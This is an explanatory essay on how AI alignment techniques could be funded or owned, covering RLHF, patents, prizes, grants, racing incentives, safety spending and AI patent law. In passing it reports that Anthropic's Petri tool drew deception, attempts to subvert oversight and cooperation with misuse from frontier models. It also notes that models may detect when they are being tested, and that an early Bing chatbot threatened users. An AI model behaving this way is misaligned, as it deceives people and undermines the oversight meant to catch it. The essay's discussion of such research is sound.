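# Should AI Alignment Techniques Be Patented, Pooled, Rewarded with Prizes or Freely Shared?

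## What is an alignment technique, and how can its inventor be rewarded?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, or for checking whether a system behaves as intended. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment by the developer's intention, since companies that offer chatbots to the public generally limit what users can get out of them. It also counts tests as alignment work because, although a test does not improve a system, a bad result can stop a company from releasing it.

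Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do much of the alignment research, alongside universities, government institutes and nonprofits. The research costs money, but others can copy a finished technique cheaply. Governments and firms have faced the same problem with medicines, machines and software, and have used patents, prizes, grants and other arrangements to address it. These differ in how much research they encourage and in who can use the results.

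### What there is to own

The best-known alignment technique is a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second program, the reward model, learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted the answers. If the two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at

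$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The program in the clips then practised by trial and error to raise its predicted score. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a workable scoring rule.

Language-model developers later adopted the recipe. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it, a developer first trains a model that can follow users' questions, then collects human preferences between answers and fits a reward model to them, and finally trains the language model to score well on the reward model.

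The idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has been public since 2017, when its inventors at the competing laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published it together, but using it also requires know-how and data that are harder to obtain. Outsiders found OpenAI's language-model version hard to reproduce, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists more than 20 implementation details that matter for doing so. Such know-how is mostly in engineers' heads. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and the vendor's default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Frontier laboratories treat such data as "a competitive moat", but academic work finds that AI-generated preferences perform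 comparably, so the data may give the laboratories less of an advantage than their conduct suggests.

An alignment technique can also be a written statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, with the reasons for them. It is also used in training. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to produce conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers, and Anthropic can train later models on all of these. The text could be owned through copyright, but Anthropic gave that up, so anyone may use the document for any purpose without asking. The announcement describes the training process only in outline, so a competitor who copied the constitution would still have to work out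 how much training to do with it, at what stage, and what to mix it with.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a tool for checking whether models are aligned. It uses AI agents to put the model being tested in invented situations and see how it behaves. A first trial on 14 frontier models, starting from 111 short instructions, brought out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with human misuse. The code and the library of scenarios are the parts that could be owned, and Anthropic made both freely available. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Petri in its research, and in May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

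A test of this kind needs upkeep. If a model detects that it is being tested, the researcher no longer learns how it behaves the rest of the time. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, must keep renewing them as models improve. This upkeep needs continued funding, which a one-off reward for an invention does not provide.

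The law protects some of these assets more than others. Copyright covers the wording of code and documents, but only a patent can stop others from using the underlying idea. Owners of data and know-how rely on contracts and secrecy, and engineers take know-how with them when they change jobs.

### Why payment and free use conflict

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Alignment techniques meet the first condition, since every developer can train with RLHF at once without hindering the others. Whether they meet the second depends on the owner, who can exclude others while a technique is secret or under patent. Economists would then call it a club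 good, like a satellite network. Publishing the technique without a patent makes it a public good, and the owner cannot easily reverse that.

Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, explain why markets handle such goods badly. Finding knowledge has a fixed cost, but using it again costs nothing. The efficient price is therefore zero, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of finding the knowledge.

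Suppose an independent laboratory could find a technique for $10 million. Six large developers would each gain $3 million from using it and two small ones $1 million each, so the technique is worth $20 million in all and is worth finding. If use is free, the laboratory earns nothing, and no single developer will spend $10 million to gain $3 million when it could wait for another to pay. If the laboratory can patent the technique, its best single price is $3 million, which brings in $18 million from the six large developers and covers the cost. The two small developers then go without, even though letting them use the technique would cost nothing.

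Spillovers are benefits of research that go to someone other than whoever paid for it. Some reach rival developers through diffusion, the spread of a technique to those who could use it, and others reach the public, who are safer without having bought anything. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds in a mathematical model that an AI provider may invest too little in safety because others receive some of the benefits. Spillovers also arise through follow-on research, which builds on an earlier invention. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier experiments with human preferences, and their work with games and simulated robots later shaped the training of chatbots. Bryan and Williams observe that no patent is strong enough to cover ideas that an invention merely inspired.

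Selling the idea privately does not solve the problem, because a buyer cannot judge what the idea is worth before hearing it and has little reason to pay afterward.

### The ways to pay

*Innovation Policy Pluralism* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2019) separates intellectual property into a reward for the inventor and a rule about who may use the result, and points out that a government can change one and keep the other. For instance, it could reward an inventor with public money and let everyone use the invention.

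The timing of the reward also matters. Ouellette (2014), in *Innovation Law Beyond IP*, imagines a project that falls $1 short of paying for itself and has a one-in-ten chance of success. A $1 grant at the start and a $10 prize on success have the same expected value. The prize gives the researcher a stronger reason to succeed, but someone who is short of funds or dislikes risk may respond more readily to a grant paid upfront.

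A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention without permission, usually for 20 years from filing, though anyone can read the patent's description of it. Users pay for the invention through licence fees or higher prices once it works.

A trade secret is valuable knowledge that its owner protects by keeping it confidential. The owner's reward comes from customers and lasts as long as the secret gives the product an advantage over competitors. Other developers don't benefit from the method unless they discover it themselves.

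In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, so a user can pay one fee instead of negotiating a separate one with each owner. The money still comes from users, after the invention, and anyone who takes the joint licence may use all the patents in the pool. An owner who wants no fee can make a patent pledge, which is a public promise not to enforce certain patents, or to license them free or on stated terms.

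With a prize, the inventor is paid by a sponsor, such as a government, foundation or company, rather than by users. An inducement prize is announced beforehand for reaching a stated goal. The sponsor pays only if someone reaches it, and can make publication a condition of winning. A retroactive prize rewards useful work already done. The sponsor does not have to describe the invention in advance, but the prize encourages research only if researchers expect to be paid. Work that wins a retroactive prize is usually already public, and so open to all.

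An advance market commitment is a binding promise to pay a set amount for each unit of a future product that meets a specification and that users adopt. The sponsor pays only after users adopt the product, so a product that works but goes unused earns nothing. The contract sets who may have the product and at what price.

Under a grant with open publication, taxpayers or donors pay before anyone knows whether the research will succeed, and everyone may use the result. The researcher keeps the money even if the project fails. Petri was developed in a similar way, except that a company paid for it and gave it away.

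| Arrangement | Who pays | When | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Users, through fees or prices | After the invention works | Licence holders; everyone once the patent ends |
| Trade secret | The owner's customers | While the secret lasts | The owner |
| Patent pool | Users, through a joint fee | After the inventions work | Anyone who takes the joint licence |
| Inducement prize | Sponsor | On reaching the goal | Whoever the prize rules allow, often everyone |
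| Retroactive prize | Sponsor | After the work has proved useful | Usually everyone |
| Advance market commitment | Sponsor, sometimes with users | As users take up the product | Users covered by the contract |
| Grant with open publication | Taxpayers or donors | Before the result | Everyone |

*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) argues that no single mechanism is best for all research and that mechanisms can be meaningfully compared only within a particular setting. Two measures matter most for alignment.

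### Research brought about and use achieved

An arrangement brings about only the research that would not have happened without it, and that research is harder to identify than the amount spent. Guest and colleagues note that the same techniques often both reduce risk and make a product more useful, and that developers already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. A grant for such work may only replace money that a company would have spent anyway. An assessment should also consider follow-on research, including any that a patent or secret prevents.

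"Use achieved" means, of the developers whose systems need a technique, the share that apply it competently. Downloads and licences are poor measures of this, as the difficulty of reproducing RLHF suggests. Making a technique free does not guarantee its use either. It may carry a safety tax, which is the cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts by using it, and a company in a hurry may be unwilling to accept these drawbacks. Wider access carries risks where a method also helps people build more capable systems.

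Incomplete use can do more harm with alignment techniques than with most inventions. If nine factories out of ten license a better machine tool, the tenth makes more expensive goods but doesn't harm its neighbours. Blomquist and colleagues describe two kinds of public good that help explain the difference. The discovery of an alignment technique is like a "single best-shot" good, where one breakthrough can serve everybody. Disease control is a "weakest-link" good, because an outbreak in one place can spread to the rest. The use of alignment techniques follows the same pattern wherever one unsafe system could endanger people everywhere.

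If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of a failure that harms everyone, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. If all ten use a technique that cuts each developer's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 1.0%. If only nine use it, the overall chance is 1.9%, and the developer without it accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

Real developers are not so alike, and a missing safeguard matters far more in one of the most capable models than in a small one. Many alignment failures also stay local. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice and damages the agency's own reputation. The weakest-link argument applies to large failures, whose victims may have no dealings with the developer. A licence fee can exclude the wrong developers in these cases, because the amount a developer will pay depends on the technique's value to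 that developer. The two small developers shut out by the $3 million price could be the ones whose failure would harm everyone else the most.

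## Do companies spend too little on alignment research?

Companies spend too little on alignment research if some techniques go unfunded even though their benefits to everyone affected would exceed their cost. The size of research budgets alone does not show whether this is happening. A small budget may be enough if few techniques are worth developing, and a large one may go to the techniques that help sales most.

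### A technique with three users

Suppose an outside inventor can develop an alignment technique for $50 million. Three developers could use it. Two value it at $30 million each and the third at $10 million. If all three adopt it, accidents become less likely, which is worth another $200 million to the public. The technique is then worth $270 million in total.

No developer would commission it alone, because none would gain more than 30. Together the three would gain 70 and could split the cost, but each would rather let the others pay.

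With a patent, the inventor earns the most from a single licence fee of 30. Two developers pay it, bringing in 60, while a fee of 10 would bring in only 30 from all three. The inventor therefore does the work, but the third developer doesn't get the technique. The public gains the full 200 only if all three adopt it, so some or all of that gain is lost.

If the technique costs 100 to invent, no patent would recover that cost. The inventor would earn at most 60 by charging every developer the same fee, and only 70 even if they could charge each developer the technique's full value to that developer. The technique is still worth 270, but most of that value goes to people who never buy it.

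These results depend on the numbers. If one developer valued the technique at 60, it would pay the 50 itself, whatever the others did. Economists call actors in this position a "privileged group", a term that Blomquist and colleagues apply to powerful states. A very large AI company could be in the same position.

### The case that companies already pay

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supports the view that companies need no outside encouragement to do alignment research. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, and it turned out to make chatbots much more useful. Such training makes a model try to do what the user asked, rather than simply continue the user's text as it otherwise tends to do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes this as the largest benefit of such methods to the companies.

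They give two further commercial reasons for safety research. One is reputation, which suffered at Microsoft when an early version of its Bing chatbot threatened users. The other is regulation, since a company that can explain its model's decisions can more easily comply with rules that require explanations. Reliability also opens new markets, because customers won't buy a surgical robot or a driverless car that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

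*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) concedes much of this, although it argues that developers should have to insure against catastrophes. Language models often state falsehoods as fact, which discourages banks from using them in their core business. A developer that fixed this problem would take customers from its rivals, so developers surely spend heavily on it. In some economic models, firms with very similar products even spend too much on safety, because each is trying to win the others' customers.

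The growth of AI companies strengthens the argument. Anthropic expected revenue of about $4.5 billion for all of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. A technique that raised revenue by 0.5% would have brought in about $22 million in 2025. At the 2026 rate it would bring in more than $330 million a year, and it might cost no more to develop. Techniques that no single company would have paid for in 2025 may now be well worth paying for.

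Companies may also have motives other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. But that duty does not specify how much to spend on research, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

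These are good reasons to expect companies to fund alignment research that improves their products, but they don't apply to techniques that mainly benefit others.

### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues looked at what three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had chosen to study. They searched the companies' websites and a public archive of research papers for work from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, a somewhat wider field than alignment. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fit it best, out of 11.

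| Category | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internal workings how it reasons | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
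| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI in new ways that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build small models that misbehave on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
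| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The first four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also judged how strong the commercial incentives were in each category and picked out three where companies had published little and seemed unlikely to do much more: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

Companies have little incentive to do some kinds of alignment research, for different reasons. Model organisms are too simple to teach a company much about making better products. Studying them can also hurt the company, because evidence that models can deceive people may bring on regulation, and a company that knew of a danger is easier to sue for negligence. When several companies' systems cause harm by interacting, it is hard to say who is to blame, so no company has much reason to prevent it.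 Safety by design may take many years and at first produce less capable systems.

These counts are out of date, and they were a rough measure even in 2024. Companies may keep research secret because publishing it would help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. The search also missed some relevant work at DeepMind on how AI systems cooperate. Trout dates the field of controlling untrusted AIs from a paper by Greenblatt and colleagues published during the study period, so companies may have had no papers on it only because the idea was new. The forecast about incentives is also open to doubt, because companies gain a commercial reason to study multi-agent safety as they sell more AI agents that must deal with one another.

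A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), found that the safety share of published research had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, up to the end of 2025, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Anthropic's share could have fallen even while its safety research grew, because its product teams may have begun to publish more. The count also gives a short post the same weight as a major paper, and doesn't separate research that helps the product from research that doesn't.

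Outside these three companies, commercial incentives have had uneven results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, a leader in AI safety regulation. This spread suggests that reputation and regulation do not reliably draw money into safety.

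### Spillovers and fixed costs

Much alignment work consists of small improvements to methods already in use. Exploratory research looks for new methods, such as proving mathematically that a system will never behave in certain ways. Trout gives two reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory research.

One is spillovers, which economists find are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets.

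The other is that a company must pay the whole cost before it gets any benefit, and the cost is the same however many customers it has. Suppose a method costs $50 million to develop and is worth 10 cents per customer. A company with 600 million customers gains $60 million and develops it. If three companies share those customers equally, each gains only $20 million, and none develops it. Competition can therefore reduce this kind of research even if nobody copies anything. But the evidence from other industries is limited. Trout cites one study in which firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and a later one that contradicts it.

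Companies have even less incentive to fund research on preventing rare catastrophes. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, but they can't tell whether a developer has cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The research therefore gives a company little reliable advantage over competitors, and a startup that must show rapid growth can easily postpone it.

Trout offers several signs that developers neglect alignment research. News reports describe companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or running them only after release. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. None of this measures spending, and the survey records opinions. But fewer people chose "much more" when the survey's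 examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests the experts were more worried about neglect of catastrophic risks.

### How competition moves resources from safety to speed

Companies may also spend less on safety because they are racing each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

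If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on balance.

A made-up case shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and every firm would lose 200 if that happened. Otherwise, the winner gains 100. A firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 120. A firm that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning adds an expected gain of 10, so it expects to lose 110. Every firm therefore joins, though all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

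The 120 is the same whether or not the firm races, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a risk all firms share doesn't affect when they release their systems, however large it is.

According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model predicts that if one company convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. Extra resources make every firm faster. They can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous when there are many, so a general subsidy to AI companies is an unreliable way to improve safety.

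The model assumes that any resources that go to safety are lost to speed, so it leaves out work like RLHF, which made systems both safer and more useful. It also assumes a very large prize for coming first. It is most relevant to research that brings the company no commercial benefit, and it does not estimate how much money real companies have moved from safety to speed. Anthropic's conduct fits one part of the model. Mowshowitz interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will let in outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but that any slowing of frontier development would have to apply across the industry.

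### How much money goes to safety

There is no good estimate of total spending on alignment research, and the clearest figures are for donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 philanthropic funders, whose entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. One of them, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of each total. The totals count some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and they include work on policy, training and biosecurity as well as technical research.

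*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that venture investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. If governments at least matched donors in 2025, the two together spent more than $1.1 billion.

Spending on AI research as a whole is far larger than philanthropic funding for safety. According to Trout, the industry spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development, and OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. If the industry spent only $20 billion on research in 2025, philanthropic safety funding was less than 3% of that.

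This comparison leaves out the developers' own safety budgets, which could change it considerably. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the investment in such jobs "a rounding error" compared with spending on capability. This is a newspaper columnist's rough estimate, and a precise one would be hard to make because the same engineer may work on making a model both safer and more useful.

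### How much would be worth spending

A small share of the industry's budget could still be enough. To judge that, one has to ask what the research could achieve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should give up today to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, the best share of income to spend, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

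Here $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $v$ is the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. If the risk is 1% and $\eta$ is only 0.01, the right-hand side is $0.01\times0.01\times180=0.018$, which justifies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

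In the main case, Jones is less cautious about what spending can do. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it, with one full year's GDP removing a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs.

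The best amount to spend was zero in 33% of the runs. This happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones finds that it is best to spend nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the main case.

None of these results includes any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending against catastrophes.

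One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what the philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". But Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, including defences against people who use AI to design a virus. Alignment research is only one of these, and it probably could not absorb so much money quickly. The weakest assumption is how well spending reduces the risk, because nobody has measured that.

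The same reasoning applies to a single technique. At $10 million a life, and with about 340 million Americans, a technique that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States alone. Its inventor could charge developers no more than it was worth to them, which might be very little.

### Which research the market pays for

A company will fund research itself when its own gain exceeds the cost. Most improvements to RLHF meet this condition, as does work to stop models from stating falsehoods or failing on unfamiliar inputs. Outside funding adds little to such research, though the public may still benefit from sharing the results with other developers.

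For some techniques, like the one that costs 50, the benefit to all developers together exceeds the cost, but the benefit to any one developer does not. A patent or an agreement to share the cost can lead to research on these techniques that would not otherwise happen. Venture investment in safety startups suggests that investors expect these companies to find techniques and tools that several developers will pay for.

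Other research, like the technique that costs 100, is worth its cost only when the public's gain is counted. Safety by design, model organisms and much exploratory work against rare catastrophes are probably of this kind. A licence fee can't pay for them, because the developers' combined gain is too small. For model organisms it may even be negative, given the risk of lawsuits and regulation. Such research will happen only if donors or governments pay for it, and some do. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

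The kinds of alignment research that companies will fund can change. A law that required companies to explain their models' decisions would make interpretability research more valuable to every developer, and a company might then fund a project that would otherwise have needed a grant. Companies also sometimes pay for work and then give it away, as Anthropic did with Petri.

Companies have good reasons to pay for safety evaluations, but also to make them easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for business have a similar incentive to be lenient, as auditors sometimes do. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations no matter how much the companies themselves spend.

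## Can alignment techniques be patented, and are they?

Patent offices in the United States and Europe grant patents on methods of training AI models, and no rule singles out alignment methods. Whether a given technique qualifies depends on how the applicant describes it and on what others have already published. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that do the most alignment research, have rarely tried to patent that work.

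### A training method before the patent office

Every patent ends with claims, numbered sentences that list the steps or parts of the invention. A competitor infringes a claim only by doing everything it lists.

Suppose a laboratory trains a chatbot to be honest, then trains it to write code, and finds that the second round of training makes it less honest. The laboratory invents a method that identifies which of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, matter most for honesty, and limits how much the second round can change them.

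US patent law excludes abstract ideas, including mathematics, and training a model is largely mathematics. Courts apply a two-step test from the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in Alice v. CLS Bank, asking whether a claim centers on an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds something inventive beyond that idea.

In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in Recentive v. Fox. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show in each area. The court found the patents ineligible. According to Crowell & Moring's *First Impressions Matter*, the court limited its ruling to patents that claim only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments", and accepted that improvements to machine learning itself could qualify. Greenberg Traurig's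 *Machine Learning Patents Ineligible in Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* explains that training a model repeatedly on new data was not such an improvement, because all machine learning works that way.

The US Patent Office then decided a case much closer to the laboratory's. Ex parte Desjardins concerned a DeepMind patent application, as Palmieri notes in *USPTO Appeals Review Panel Vacates PTAB Section 101 Rejection*. A model that learns several tasks in turn tends to lose its earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind claimed a way of adjusting the parameters for a second task while protecting performance on the first. The office's appeal board rejected the claim as abstract, but in September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director reversed that finding.

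*Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memo to the office's examiners, explains the panel's reasoning. The panel agreed that the claim contained mathematics, but found that the claimed invention as a whole improved how the model itself works, because the model kept its earlier skills and the system needed less storage.

The laboratory's method could pass for the same reason. Kim tells examiners to look for enough detail that an expert would recognise the improvement, and then check that the claim includes the steps that produce it. A claim to "training a model so that it stays honest" would probably fail, because it covers an outcome rather than a particular way of reaching it. The decision binds examiners but not courts, so a court could still invalidate a patent the office had granted.

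Europe excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting. In practice, almost any method that uses a computer avoids this exclusion, but when the European Patent Office later judges whether the method is inventive, it counts only the features that contribute to a technical effect. Controlling a real robot and reducing a computer's memory use are technical, but sorting documents purely by their content is not. The office might also consider making a chatbot's answers more honest non-technical. RLHF could therefore have been easier to patent in Europe as a way to train robots than as a way to train chatbots. China, Japan and South Korea are more permissive than the United States, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge*.

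An invention must also be new, and an inventor's own paper can destroy its novelty. In Europe, a paper or conference talk even one day before the application normally rules out a patent, and the exceptions cover little more than leaks in breach of confidence. The United States lets inventors apply up to a year after they publish. If the laboratory posts a paper on 1 March 2027, it can apply in the United States until 1 March 2028, but in Europe it must apply by the day the paper appears.

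A laboratory that plans ahead can therefore apply for a patent and publish the next day. OpenAI does this with its products. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (PatentVest, 2026) reviewed all 69 of the company's patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) and found that OpenAI applied for a patent on its Canvas writing tool three days before launching it, and on its Sora video generator the day before announcing it.

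OpenAI published RLHF with DeepMind in 2017 and described its own language-model version in January 2022, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. According to PatentVest, the company filed no patent applications of its own before mid-2022, and none it has filed since covers RLHF. The grace periods for both publications have run out, so nobody can now apply to patent what they describe, though a new improvement to RLHF could still qualify for a patent.

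A new method cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a skilled person who knew the earlier work. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out that the Desjardins panel left DeepMind's application under rejection for obviousness, so the company had won on eligibility but had not yet won a patent. IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) quotes the panel's view that the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure are the proper tools for limiting the scope of patents.

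Obviousness could be the hardest test for the laboratory. DeepMind has already described how to protect an earlier skill during later training, and an examiner could argue that honesty is just another skill. The laboratory would need to add something that would not be obvious from DeepMind's work, perhaps a new way to find the parameters that matter for honesty. Alignment researchers publish a great deal, so examiners have plenty of earlier work to cite.

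Finally, the application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. It does not have to include code, as IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* notes. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, if the technical effect depends on particular features of the training data, the applicant must describe those features but generally does not have to provide the data. A reader who commented on the IPKat article overstated this requirement, expecting few AI patents in Europe because applicants would have to reveal their training data.

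### Why a valid patent may be hard to use

Patent offices normally keep an application confidential for 18 months, and the owner cannot sue until the office grants the patent. A grant can take three to five years, according to IPKat, though OpenAI has sought faster treatment and received some patents within nine or ten months. Frontier developers replace their models several times in 18 months, so a competitor may independently invent the same method and build it into several models before learning of the patent. The method may also be obsolete by the time the patent is granted.

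Infringement is also hard to detect. A competitor would use the laboratory's method during training, inside its own data centre, and outsiders would see only the finished model. If the competitor's chatbot stays honest after learning to code, the competitor may have used the patented method or any of several others. A court can order a company to hand over its training records, but the patent owner first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible case.

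Patent owners sometimes sue over training. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic, alleging that the use of attention in training Claude infringed its patents. Attention lets a model weigh different parts of its input. Nearly every large language model uses some form of it, so a plaintiff can suspect its use without inside information. An unusual method for preserving a model's honesty would be much harder for a patent owner to detect.

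Patents are also national, so an owner cannot use one country's patent to sue over infringement in another (Calvin and Leung, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, 2020). A company with data centres in several countries could train its models where the laboratory has no patent. The laboratory could apply in more countries, but each application adds to the cost.

A competitor that licenses a patent may also have to buy the inventor's help, because the patent may not disclose everything needed to use the technique. A patent on RLHF could have covered training a reward model on human comparisons without revealing the human preference data or many of the implementation details that later gave outsiders trouble. US applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 failing to do so has not been a ground for cancelling a patent. IPKat observes that OpenAI's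 text, image and code patents describe its models and training only broadly. PatentVest found more substance in a patent on the company's speech-recognition system, Whisper, which gives many concrete numbers.

### What the companies have patented

OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few patents compared with older technology companies. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports figures from IFI Claims, a patent data company, for US applications on AI in 2025.

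| Company | US applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found a similar pattern in its 2026 update on generative AI. The number of generative AI patent families published worldwide doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Google had 1,083 in total, while OpenAI held 35 filings as of late 2025. WIPO describes OpenAI's patents as protecting particular product features and infers that the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

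PatentVest's larger count of 69 families for OpenAI dates from July 2026 and includes 20 that OpenAI acquired by buying two startups. Anthropic bought most of its portfolio, which Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) put at 18 families as of September 2025. According to PatentVest, Anthropic itself originally filed only about one of its families, for an agent that operates a computer. These counts miss recent applications that are still confidential, so either company could have applied for alignment patents since early 2025 without outsiders knowing.

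PatentVest concludes that none of OpenAI's patents covers an alignment method, though at least one mentions aligning a model. IPKat quotes a claim from that patent, US 11,983,488, which was granted for generating and editing text. The claim's steps include "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning", through repeated cycles of training on data such as labelled examples or demonstrations.

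On its own, that step could describe much of alignment research, but a competitor infringes only by carrying out the whole claim. The claim also requires the system to start from an empty prompt, write text according to a user's instructions, and then replace part of that text when the user gives new ones. A developer who aligns a model without offering this kind of editing does not infringe.

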